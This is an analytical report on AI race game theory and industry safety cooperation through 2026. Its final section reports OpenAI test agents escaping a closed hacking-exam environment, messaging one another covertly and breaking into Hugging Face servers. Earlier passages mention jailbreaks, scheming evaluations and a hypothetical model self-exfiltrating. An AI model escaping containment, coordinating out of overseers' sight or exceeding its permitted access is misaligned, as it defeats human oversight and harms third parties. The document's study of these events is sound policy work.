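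Cooperation is easier for the Alliance than for most groups of rivals. Its members mainly protect customers from outsiders, not from dangers that their own products create, and the data they receive improve those products. A chemical company gets no comparable benefit from cutting its emissions. The membership rule would also do little to encourage safety measures that benefit everyone, since nobody can withhold cleaner air from a company that refuses to help pay for it.

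### Nine vaccine makers before an election

On 8 September 2020, nine companies developing Covid-19 vaccines, including Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, promised not to seek approval or emergency authorisation until a large final-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective.

President Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves US medicines, had recently authorised two Covid-19 treatments on weak evidence, then revoked one of the authorisations. Many Americans feared that it would rush a vaccine too. The share of Americans who said they would take one fell from 72 per cent in May to 51 per cent in September, according to the Pew Research Center.

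The first company to win approval stood to gain a great deal, but a bad vaccine could have turned people against all the companies. They were therefore protecting a shared reputation before anything had happened to it. Covid-19 was a disaster, but the public did not blame vaccine makers for it. The industry also had past disasters of its own, including a faulty batch of polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories that paralysed about 200 people and killed ten in 1955.

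The companies kept their promise. Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November and Moderna on 30 November, both after large trials had found their vaccines highly effective. But this is weak evidence that such a pledge can last. Pfizer and Moderna had to hold back for less than three months, under close public scrutiny, and were already running the trials they had promised to complete. The pledge had no inspectors or penalties, and it was never tested by a change of management, a bad financial year or a long period without that scrutiny.

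The FDA may also have done more than the pledge to prevent haste. Pfizer had planned to look at its trial results after only 32 infections, which the pledge arguably allowed because the trial was large enough. The company dropped that early look after talking to the FDA. In October the agency told all developers that it wanted at least two months of safety data on half of the participants, counted from their last dose. That made an application before the election practically impossible. The pledge may still have helped the agency keep to its standard, because no leading company was publicly asking for a lower one.

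### What took the place of a disaster

The mill owners faced rising insurance bills, and the security companies wanted data that their rivals held. Both groups expected to profit from cooperating, so neither needed a disaster to start. The DNA suppliers had less to gain commercially, and most of the pressure on them came from officials and large customers. After one kind of attack, those officials and customers worried about another kind that had not happened. The pressure on the vaccine makers came from a loss of public trust shortly before an election.

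Durable safety cooperation can therefore arise without a visible disaster. The early mill mutuals and the Cyber Threat Alliance are the clearest examples. The DNA consortium also qualifies by the definition used here, although it might not exist without the anthrax letters. The vaccine pledge did not last long enough to count as durable.

These cases were chosen as likely exceptions, so they cannot show how common such cooperation is. They do suggest that, without a disaster, companies must have something to lose by staying out. In the three arrangements that lasted, a company that did not join could miss out on cheaper insurance, its rivals' data or a large customer's business. DNA suppliers whose customers did not care about screening had the least to lose, and many of them stayed out.

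## Whether shared danger alone can restrain an AI race: the formal models

The mill owners and security companies that cooperated without a disaster would have lost cheap insurance or access to their rivals' data if they hadn't joined. AI developers could lose far more, because a catastrophe caused by one of them might put them all out of business. Fear of that loss might lead them to slow down together before a catastrophe happened.

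The chief executives of two rival AI firms discussed a pause in development at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate one if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who went on to call publicly for slower development that September, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what coordination would take.

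*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early game-theoretic model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. If two teams dread a rival's success as much as a disaster, and skill can matter as much as cutting corners, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent when nobody knows how capable either team is. It rises to 67 per cent when both know, because a leader with a close rival cuts more corners to stay ahead. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 per cent. Hassabis and Amodei had in mind teams slowing down in return for a rival's restraint, which is impossible in this model because each team chooses only once.

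### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that react to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause (speed 0) to racing (speed 1). A safety threshold, the level of capability that current research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk can grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. Pacing means keeping capability level with the threshold by developing at speed *g*.

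Until a disaster happens, each firm earns

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally. They count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would slow down more readily.

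The results depend on the hazard, which is roughly the chance of disaster per year while the firms race. Because the hazard may rise as they get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing worth the same. They then look for equilibria, meaning pairs of plans that neither firm would gain by abandoning on its own. There are three regions:

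- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing forever is not.

In the example below, *g* is 0.5, α is 0.5, β is 0.3, and the firms discount future profits at 0.3 a year. Both firms start at the safety threshold, and the hazard is constant above it. Their profits grow at 0.2 a year if both race and at 0.1 if both pace.

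A stream of profit, measured in years of current profit, is worth 1/(discount rate − growth rate). The discount rate is 0.3. Profit grows at 0.1 under pacing, so pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or 5. Profit grows at 0.2 under racing, but the hazard adds to the discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + hazard).

| Hazard a year | Chance of disaster within five years of racing | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria |
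|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22% | 5 | 6.67 | Racing |
| 0.10 | 39% | 5 | 5 | Both |
| 0.15 | 53% | 5 | 4 | Both |
| 0.30 | 78% | 5 | 2.5 | Pacing |

Just below the lower cutoff of 0.10 a year, the firms would race despite a 39 per cent chance of losing everything within five years. So a shared danger can be very large and still not slow anyone, if the profits from racing grow fast enough. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

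Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75, pacing firms would give up half as much growth, and the lower cutoff would fall to 0.05.

### Why firms may race when both would rather pace

At a hazard of 0.15, each firm gets a payoff of 5 if all pace and 4 if all race, but racing is still an equilibrium. The next table gives one firm's payoff at that hazard if each firm chooses a speed and keeps to it forever.

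| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 5 | 2 |
| Firm races | 10 | 4 |

If the rival will race regardless, the firm gets 4 by racing and 2 by pacing. Pacing would lose it customers without making it any safer, because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead, and that would then be the rival. If each firm expects the other to race, both race.

Pacing lasts only if the firms respond to each other. A firm that broke away from a rival that kept pacing would get 10. But in the pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races to catch up, so the firm that breaks away gets about 4, less than the 5 it had while pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is no higher than the upper cutoff, the threat of racing forever after any breach can sustain permanent pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing.

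Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In this middle region, mutual restraint is the better outcome for both sides, but racing is also a rational response to a rival that races. The outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

Above the upper cutoff, a leading firm would slow down even if it expected its rival never to. A firm that is ahead controls the danger until its rival catches up. In the example, pacing for a year lowers such a firm's profits by about 22 per cent. At a hazard of 0.15, pacing avoids a 14 per cent chance of disaster that year, which is too small to justify the lost profits. At 0.30 it avoids a 26 per cent chance, so the firm slows down. Racing forever therefore stops being an equilibrium above a hazard of 0.25.

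The cutoff uses α rather than α − β because the rival races either way, so the leader gives up all the growth from its own progress without the offsetting benefit of a slower rival.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

A company's most advanced AI model is often unreleased, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag before new capabilities become visible. During the lag, these capabilities earn no money and endanger nobody. But a firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead while its unsuspecting rival keeps pacing itself.

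At a hazard of 0.15, breaking away is worth 4 if there is no lag. Its value rises with the lag and reaches 5, the value of pacing, when the lag is about 1.8 years. Joint pacing cannot last if the lag is any longer. At a hazard of 0.12, the limit is only about eight months. Joint pacing can last with a lag of any length if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, but it cannot last even without a lag if the hazard is below the lower one.

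Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies, such as staff from METR, which tests AI models. But their calculation leaves out accidents with unreleased models. If those models are also dangerous, a firm that races in secret exposes itself and its rival to disaster earlier than the calculation assumes.

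More visibility can make a race more dangerous, as it did in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops developing can never start again, the outcome depends on how quickly firms see a rival stop. If everyone sees a stop at once, firms stop in time, because once the first has stopped, the second alone decides whether the danger continues. If news travels slowly enough, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium.

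Partial transparency can be worse than either more or less of it, at least when each firm doubts that its rival will ever stop. In one example, the hazard is extreme, at 1 a year, and each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at only about 8 per cent. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each waits for the other to stop first, and both race to disaster. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worth the risk.

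### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the paper that expects little from warning shots, is much more pessimistic about shared danger. Its two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the game then ends. Their payoffs are

leader = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

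follower = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

where *V* is the value of the prize, *S* the follower's share of it, π the chance that the AI is safe, *D* what a disaster would cost each player, and *I* the cost of deployment. The race is close to winner-takes-all, so *S* is near zero.

For instance, let *V* be 100, π 0.8, *D* 500, *I* 20 and *S* zero. The leader expects 80 − 100 − 20, or −40. The follower expects −100, because it faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize. A player that has to be one or the other is better off by 60 as the leader, although it expects a net loss from deploying.

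If *D* were 5,000, the leader would expect −940 and the follower −1,000. The difference would still be 60, because both payoffs include the same expected loss from disaster.

The suicide region is the range of prizes for which players rush to deploy at an expected loss. In this example it runs from 25 to 150, and when *D* rises to 5,000 its upper limit rises to 1,275. Greater danger therefore leads players to deploy in more cases where they would have been better off if nobody had.

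A warning shot that raised everyone's estimate of *D* would therefore not slow the race, and might even speed it up. If a player thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, it has another reason to go first. With *D* at 500, preventing the rival's riskier deployment is worth 50 to the player. If an accident persuades it that *D* is 1,000, that value rises to 100.

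Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that firms may race at an expected loss. In their model this happens when the market is above a critical size, so a bigger prize can leave the firms worse off.

Liability can restrain the leader even when fear of a disaster does not, because it falls only on the player that deploys. In the example, a liability of 300 for unsafe AI would cost the leader an expected 60 and remove its advantage. The liability must be twice *D* to make the leader as cautious as both players together would want, since a disaster hurts both of them. The paper proposes that companies deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. It acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller sums would still help.

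Sharing the prize would also work. If the follower were sure of 37.5 per cent of it, neither player would gain by going first.

### Why the models disagree

The models agree that shared danger gives a firm no reason to slow down if its rival is certain to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, when the firms are level, a firm that slows down alone does not change the chance of disaster. The models disagree about whether the rival is certain to race.

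The suicide-region calculation compares leading with following but leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys yet. If waiting together is worth 0 to each player, a player that expects its rival to wait will wait too, since deploying would lower its payoff from 0 to −40. A player that expects its rival to deploy tomorrow will deploy today, since leading is worth −40 and following −100. Waiting and rushing are then both stable, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region.

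The size of the disaster also matters. If *D* were only 100, the leader would expect a gain of 40 and would deploy regardless of what its rival did. Waiting becomes stable only when *D* is above 300. A warning that raised the estimate of *D* from 100 to 500 could make restraint possible but would not guarantee it.

The paper discusses a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which similarly finds that restraint is stable if the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of going first. The paper argues that the RAND model describes players before a race begins, whereas once a race is under way, each player has to assume the other will accelerate. The cancellation depends on this assumption about what the players expect, which may be true.

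Two other assumptions also favor racing over restraint. Deployment happens once and ends the game, so no player can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. The loser gets almost nothing, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm that falls behind still earns money and can catch up.

The second picture seems closer to the AI industry so far, in which companies release one model after another and keep their customers when a rival briefly pulls ahead. The suicide region would become more realistic if companies believed that a single advance, such as an AI able to improve itself rapidly, would decide the race. According to the paper, monitoring should calm the early stages of a race but fail near the end, when a player that thinks it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system first.

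An experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how people behave in such a race. Volunteers were paired and chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step forward. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it added to their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

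People took unsafe steps about as often when the risk was 60 per cent as when it was 90. They were much more likely to take one when their opponent had just done so, and falling behind also seemed to encourage it. This suggests that once the danger is large, a rival's conduct may matter more than any further increase in the danger. But the findings about opponents and falling behind came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had found nothing. Each player also bore a private risk, so the experiment did not test fear of a shared disaster.

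Neither formal model covers an accident that hurts one firm much more than the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ruins both firms completely. A real disaster might bankrupt the company responsible and send its customers to a competitor, or kill many people without costing any AI company much money. Firms that cared only about profit would then have less reason to slow down than they do in the model.

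### What an accident could change

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster puts both firms out of business, so they cannot learn from it. A smaller accident could still lead them to slow down by changing their beliefs about the hazard.

Suppose the firms in the earlier example are unsure whether the hazard is 0.05 or 0.15. Racing is worth 6.67 in the first case and 4 in the second, so pacing is the better choice for both firms only if they are at least 62.5 per cent sure of the higher figure. If they start at 50 per cent, an event that is twice as likely under the higher hazard raises that to 67 per cent, which is enough. The event could be one that hurts nobody, such as a near miss or a laboratory test in which an AI system evaded its controls.

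More sceptical firms need stronger evidence. If they start by giving the higher hazard a 30 per cent probability, the same event raises that probability only to 46 per cent. An event ten times as likely under the higher hazard as under the lower one would raise it to 81 per cent. A serious accident might provide evidence that strong, but so might several independent test results that agree. The case for needing a disaster is strongest when firms initially doubt the danger and have few other ways to measure it.

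Even firms that agree about the hazard may keep racing in the middle region, because each will slow down only if it expects the other to. A visible accident could help, since every firm would know that its rivals had seen it too. A published test result might have the same effect, but a confidential one would not. A public commitment by a leading firm might also help, much as H&M's decision to sign the Bangladesh safety agreement changed what smaller retailers could expect.

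An accident can also lead governments to change the rules, for example by making developers liable or requiring them to let inspectors in. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, this is the only way a warning shot is likely to restrain the race. But legislators can impose liability without waiting for an accident, and in the models the law has the same effect whatever prompted it.

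*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that warning shots are more useful early in AI development, when there is more time to act on them, but that the attention they attract may not solve difficult problems.

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives another reason to want warnings early. Firms already ahead of the safety threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. At a hazard of 0.15, two firms level with each other will pause only if safety needs less than about a year to catch up. At 0.30, they will wait up to about 2.3 years. If safety would take longer than that to catch up when an accident convinces them of the danger, they will keep racing.

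## What AI developers had built together by mid-2026

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two AI firms can hold each other back only if each can see what the other is doing and respond to it. By mid-2026, before the security breach that July, the leading developers could keep each other informed through an industry body, an agreement to share information about threats, and public promises to governments. Two of them had also tested each other's models, but none of these arrangements gave one company power over another.

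### A forum with six members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum still had the same six members in June 2026. Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer had joined.

No AI disaster had happened when the Forum began. In their announcement, published by Anthropic (2023), the founders said they aimed to support safety research, identify good practice and share information. Government pressure is a more likely explanation for the timing. Days earlier, all four founders had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including one to set up or join a forum for sharing information. In Fortune, Confino (2023) described the Forum as an attempt to shape the coming rules and perhaps the industry's first real lobby, though the Forum says it does not lobby.

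According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company that wants to join must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and it must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks. Its safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research and help fund the Forum for at least three years, which is two years less than the definition of durable cooperation requires.

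The Forum's published terms include no power to inspect or fine members and no consequence for a member that stops meeting the entry conditions. Members fund the Forum, and their representatives make up its board. In 2025, four of the six board members worked in policy or public affairs. INPO, by contrast, reports a nuclear plant's failings directly to the operator's chief executive.

The Forum is also small. Its revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). If the six members paid equal shares, each contributed about $500,000. INPO's 2010 budget was nearly twice that per reactor. The Forum counts as safety cooperation because its members bear a cost, but that cost is trivial for companies of this size.

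The founders and several philanthropic donors also created a $12 million fund for safety research. The fund gave just over $9 million to 23 recipients in its first two rounds of grants. One recipient built a 322-question test of whether a model can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses. By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 briefs and five technical reports on subjects such as how to test models for dangerous capabilities. Any developer can read these without joining the Forum.

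### What the members tell one another

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share safety information. It took the Forum about a year to work out the scope and the legal protections. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model, including jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round its safeguards.
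- Threats are attempts to steal a model or tamper with it.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The last category is probably the most sensitive commercially, because a company that reports a dangerous new ability also tells its rivals how far its research has got. Hidden progress of this kind makes restraint hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The agreement tries to protect the company that shares by letting members use what they learn only for listed safety purposes, such as testing models or strengthening safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

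The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and computer security requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work. But the update does not give the number of warnings, name a company that sent one, or describe a weakness that a member fixed as a result. In a November 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute had already found the details of how the agreement was used unclear.

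Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. Publishing only the number of warnings exchanged would reveal much less. NASA has long published the number of reports it receives from pilots and others in aviation without identifying who sent them. Without similar figures from the Forum, outsiders can't tell whether its members exchange warnings every day or a few times a year.

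Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum has announced no minimum contribution, so a member could read its rivals' warnings and send few of its own. The Cyber Threat Alliance solved this problem by requiring members to contribute. The Forum also planned to try sharing with other frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute had found no public evidence that xAI regularly shared information about incidents or model failures with other companies.

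In June 2026, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that companies still needed guidance on which security information they could share under antitrust and export-control law (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He thought such guidance would be especially valuable for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, sometimes without permission.

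Meserole also said the Forum had done its work in anticipation of the capabilities models now have. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum similarly argued for acting early, warning that today's arrangements would be hard to revise once a major incident forced companies to decide under pressure. The Forum is therefore some evidence that rivals can begin cooperating on safety without a disaster when the cooperation demands little of them. But the Forum can't count as durable until July 2028, or the sharing agreement until March 2030.

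### Promises to governments

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on the models' limitations.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

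The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent and Apple worst with 13. The companies did especially badly on the commitment to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure better than they measure conduct. A company with excellent but secret security would have scored zero on model weights, and the companies had not promised to publish most of this information. Some companies also got full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound because they made no models that produced either.

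The six Forum members averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The Forum deserves little credit for this gap, because its members are large developers that work on the most advanced models, while some of the commitments hardly suited the other companies. One of the 30 points was for sharing information about risks, and companies mostly earned it by belonging to the Forum, but it accounts for only a tenth of the gap.

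The pledge made around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 was more demanding. Twenty companies agreed to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable and to publish a safety framework explaining how they would stay below it. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. By late 2025, eight of the 20 had published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

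The other 12 had published frameworks, but most were vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

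A low score does not prove that a company is careless, because the researchers judged what companies had written, not what they did, and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. The frameworks' wording is a more serious problem. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several measured their risk against their competitors', which would let standards fall across the industry. Some had also weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation.

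*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that it is often hard to know whether a company follows its framework. Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

Under the Seoul pledge, each AI developer chose its own limits and then judged whether it had reached them. The car makers' braking pledge was no easier to enforce, but it had a numerical target and its results were published every year.

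### Two rivals test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards so the tests could run, according to OpenAI (2025).

OpenAI found that the Claude models kept to their original instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were more vulnerable to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to test whether a model makes things up, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made things up more often. In OpenAI's tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, which is deceptive behaviour in pursuit of a hidden aim.

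PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models but found worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with something harmful. Every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

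This was the closest the developers had come to INPO's peer reviews. It was also more open than those reviews, because both companies published the results, including unflattering ones about their own models. However, OpenAI cautioned against exact comparisons. People trying to break OpenAI's models had written some of the test questions, so those questions might not have revealed weaknesses in the Claude models.

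The tests also came too late to affect a release, because all the models were already on the market. OpenAI had even launched GPT-5, the successor to its tested models, before it published the findings. Unlike INPO's grades, the findings carried no penalty. Each company could only publish its findings and hope that the other would act on them.

### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace.

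The formal models support part of this argument, since in them a firm gains nothing by slowing down alone when an equally matched rival is certain to race. Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic's policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did so too. This conditional offer could restrain rivals more than its old promise to pause no matter what they did, which would have let a competitor carry on and take Anthropic's customers. Under the new offer, a competitor that wants a slower race has to slow down itself.

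But Anthropic's "expect to" is weaker than a promise, and the other developers would have to make similar offers. They would also need an agreed way to prove to one another that they had slowed down, and they had none. The Forum does not inspect its members, and the sharing agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, not how fast each company is training its next model.

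### No joint plan for an emergency

Mengesha is mainly concerned with what happens after safety measures fail. Companies' safety policies describe what each company will do when its own model reaches a certain level of capability, but not how several companies would respond together to an accident.

Suppose a model copies itself out of its developer's computers but fails to make itself any more capable. The developers have no common scale for how serious this is and no agreed list of whom to tell. Each would also have to guess whether its rivals were about to restrict their own models. (The Forum has since drafted a common scale, but only for jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks.)

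Uncertainty of this kind can prevent cooperation even among people who want it. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a climate catastrophe. When the players did not know exactly how much money was needed, contributions collapsed because each player doubted that the others would pay their share.

Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of emergency scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would then do and what resources it had set aside. Participants could see enough of each other's plans to find gaps and contradictions before an emergency.

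Companies may prefer vague plans, which leave them free to decide later. They might also file impressive plans that they don't intend to carry out. Mengesha therefore suggests rewarding companies that write good plans, for instance by making them eligible for government contracts, and requiring companies to post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. These incentives would need a government willing to create them, but volunteers could start a simpler version with a few scenarios and regular exercises.

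### New laws, but little shared risk

By mid-2026 AI developers faced new regulation, which can push rivals to cooperate without a disaster. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice under the AI Act must give regulators a framework that meets set criteria and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity.

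These laws give each company separate duties, so a developer gains little under them by making its rivals safer. A $1 million fine would also be small for the largest developers. Both laws had already passed, so joint action could no longer prevent them, but it could still influence how regulators applied them or whether stricter laws followed.

The threat of a federal law in the United States was weaker. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to frontier models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026). If firms cooperate mainly to avoid a law, as Maxwell and colleagues theorize, a voluntary framework gives them little reason to do anything expensive.

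There was less evidence that one developer's failure would hurt the others. Trout thinks this depends on the kind of failure. Customers can compare how often chatbots make things up, so a company with an unreliable product mostly harms itself. But Trout expects that a rare catastrophe, an "AI Three Mile Island", could damage the whole industry and perhaps cause a new "AI winter", a long collapse in investment and interest.

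Trout's argument relies on comparisons with nuclear power and aviation, because no such AI accident had happened. An event study like Barnett and King's would be difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet have publicly traded shares, and the share prices of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also reflected their many other businesses. A failure at one developer could also help its rivals if its customers switched to them.

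Even developers with no interest in profit would have a reason to share information. Trout points to the unilateralist's curse, in which many well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, so the most mistaken of them may decide for everybody. Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one wrongly releases such a system is 23 per cent with five developers and 40 per cent with ten. A developer that heard its rivals' doubts first might avoid the mistake. Trout sees the beginnings of this kind of sharing in the Forum, but thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

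AI developers had no arrangement for sharing liability. If one company's model had caused $20 billion of damage, the others would have owed nothing. Several insurers had begun to cover AI products, but only for small and medium-sized accidents. Developers might also expect help from a government that considered them vital to the economy or national security, which would give them less reason to insure one another.

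A law could make all developers contribute to damages that the company at fault could not pay. Trout doubts that this would be enough, because nuclear operators were under a similar rule but formed a mutual insurer only after Three Mile Island.

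## The AI incidents of 2026 and the plan for a joint standards body

By December 2026, AI developers had been through a run of incidents that alarmed many of their own staff but killed nobody, and nothing like Three Mile Island. Three of the largest companies also had a plan for a joint standards body. If the incidents led to the plan, rivals can begin to cooperate on safety after something much smaller than a disaster. But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed such a body a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the year's most serious incident, which makes it less clear that the incidents led to the plan.

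### Mythos and the first restrictions

On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic had discovered this dangerous ability itself and announced it, so the incident was not an accident. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the news prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper.

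In June the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment and agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

By then, the heads of the three leading developers were all asking for outside tests of the most advanced models, though they disagreed about who should be in charge. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for an agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with power to block a model's release. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that large developers already had the lawyers and security staff to get through complex certification, which start-ups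 would find much harder.

On 14 July Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator. Industry would provide most of the money, and the federal government would oversee the body. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

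Hassabis had spent months briefing officials and rival executives on the plan, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He told Axios that AI's existing cyber risks were "warning shots" and that the June restrictions had been "a bit of a wake-up call". The reasons he gave were therefore a worrying new ability and the government's improvised response to it, rather than an accident.

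### The breach at Hugging Face

While Hassabis was preparing to publish, OpenAI was testing several models on a difficult hacking exam. It ran the exam in a closed environment that was supposed to keep the models off the internet. The models worked as agents, meaning each copy pursued its own task over many steps without human direction.

The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages and 700 of the agents joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems.

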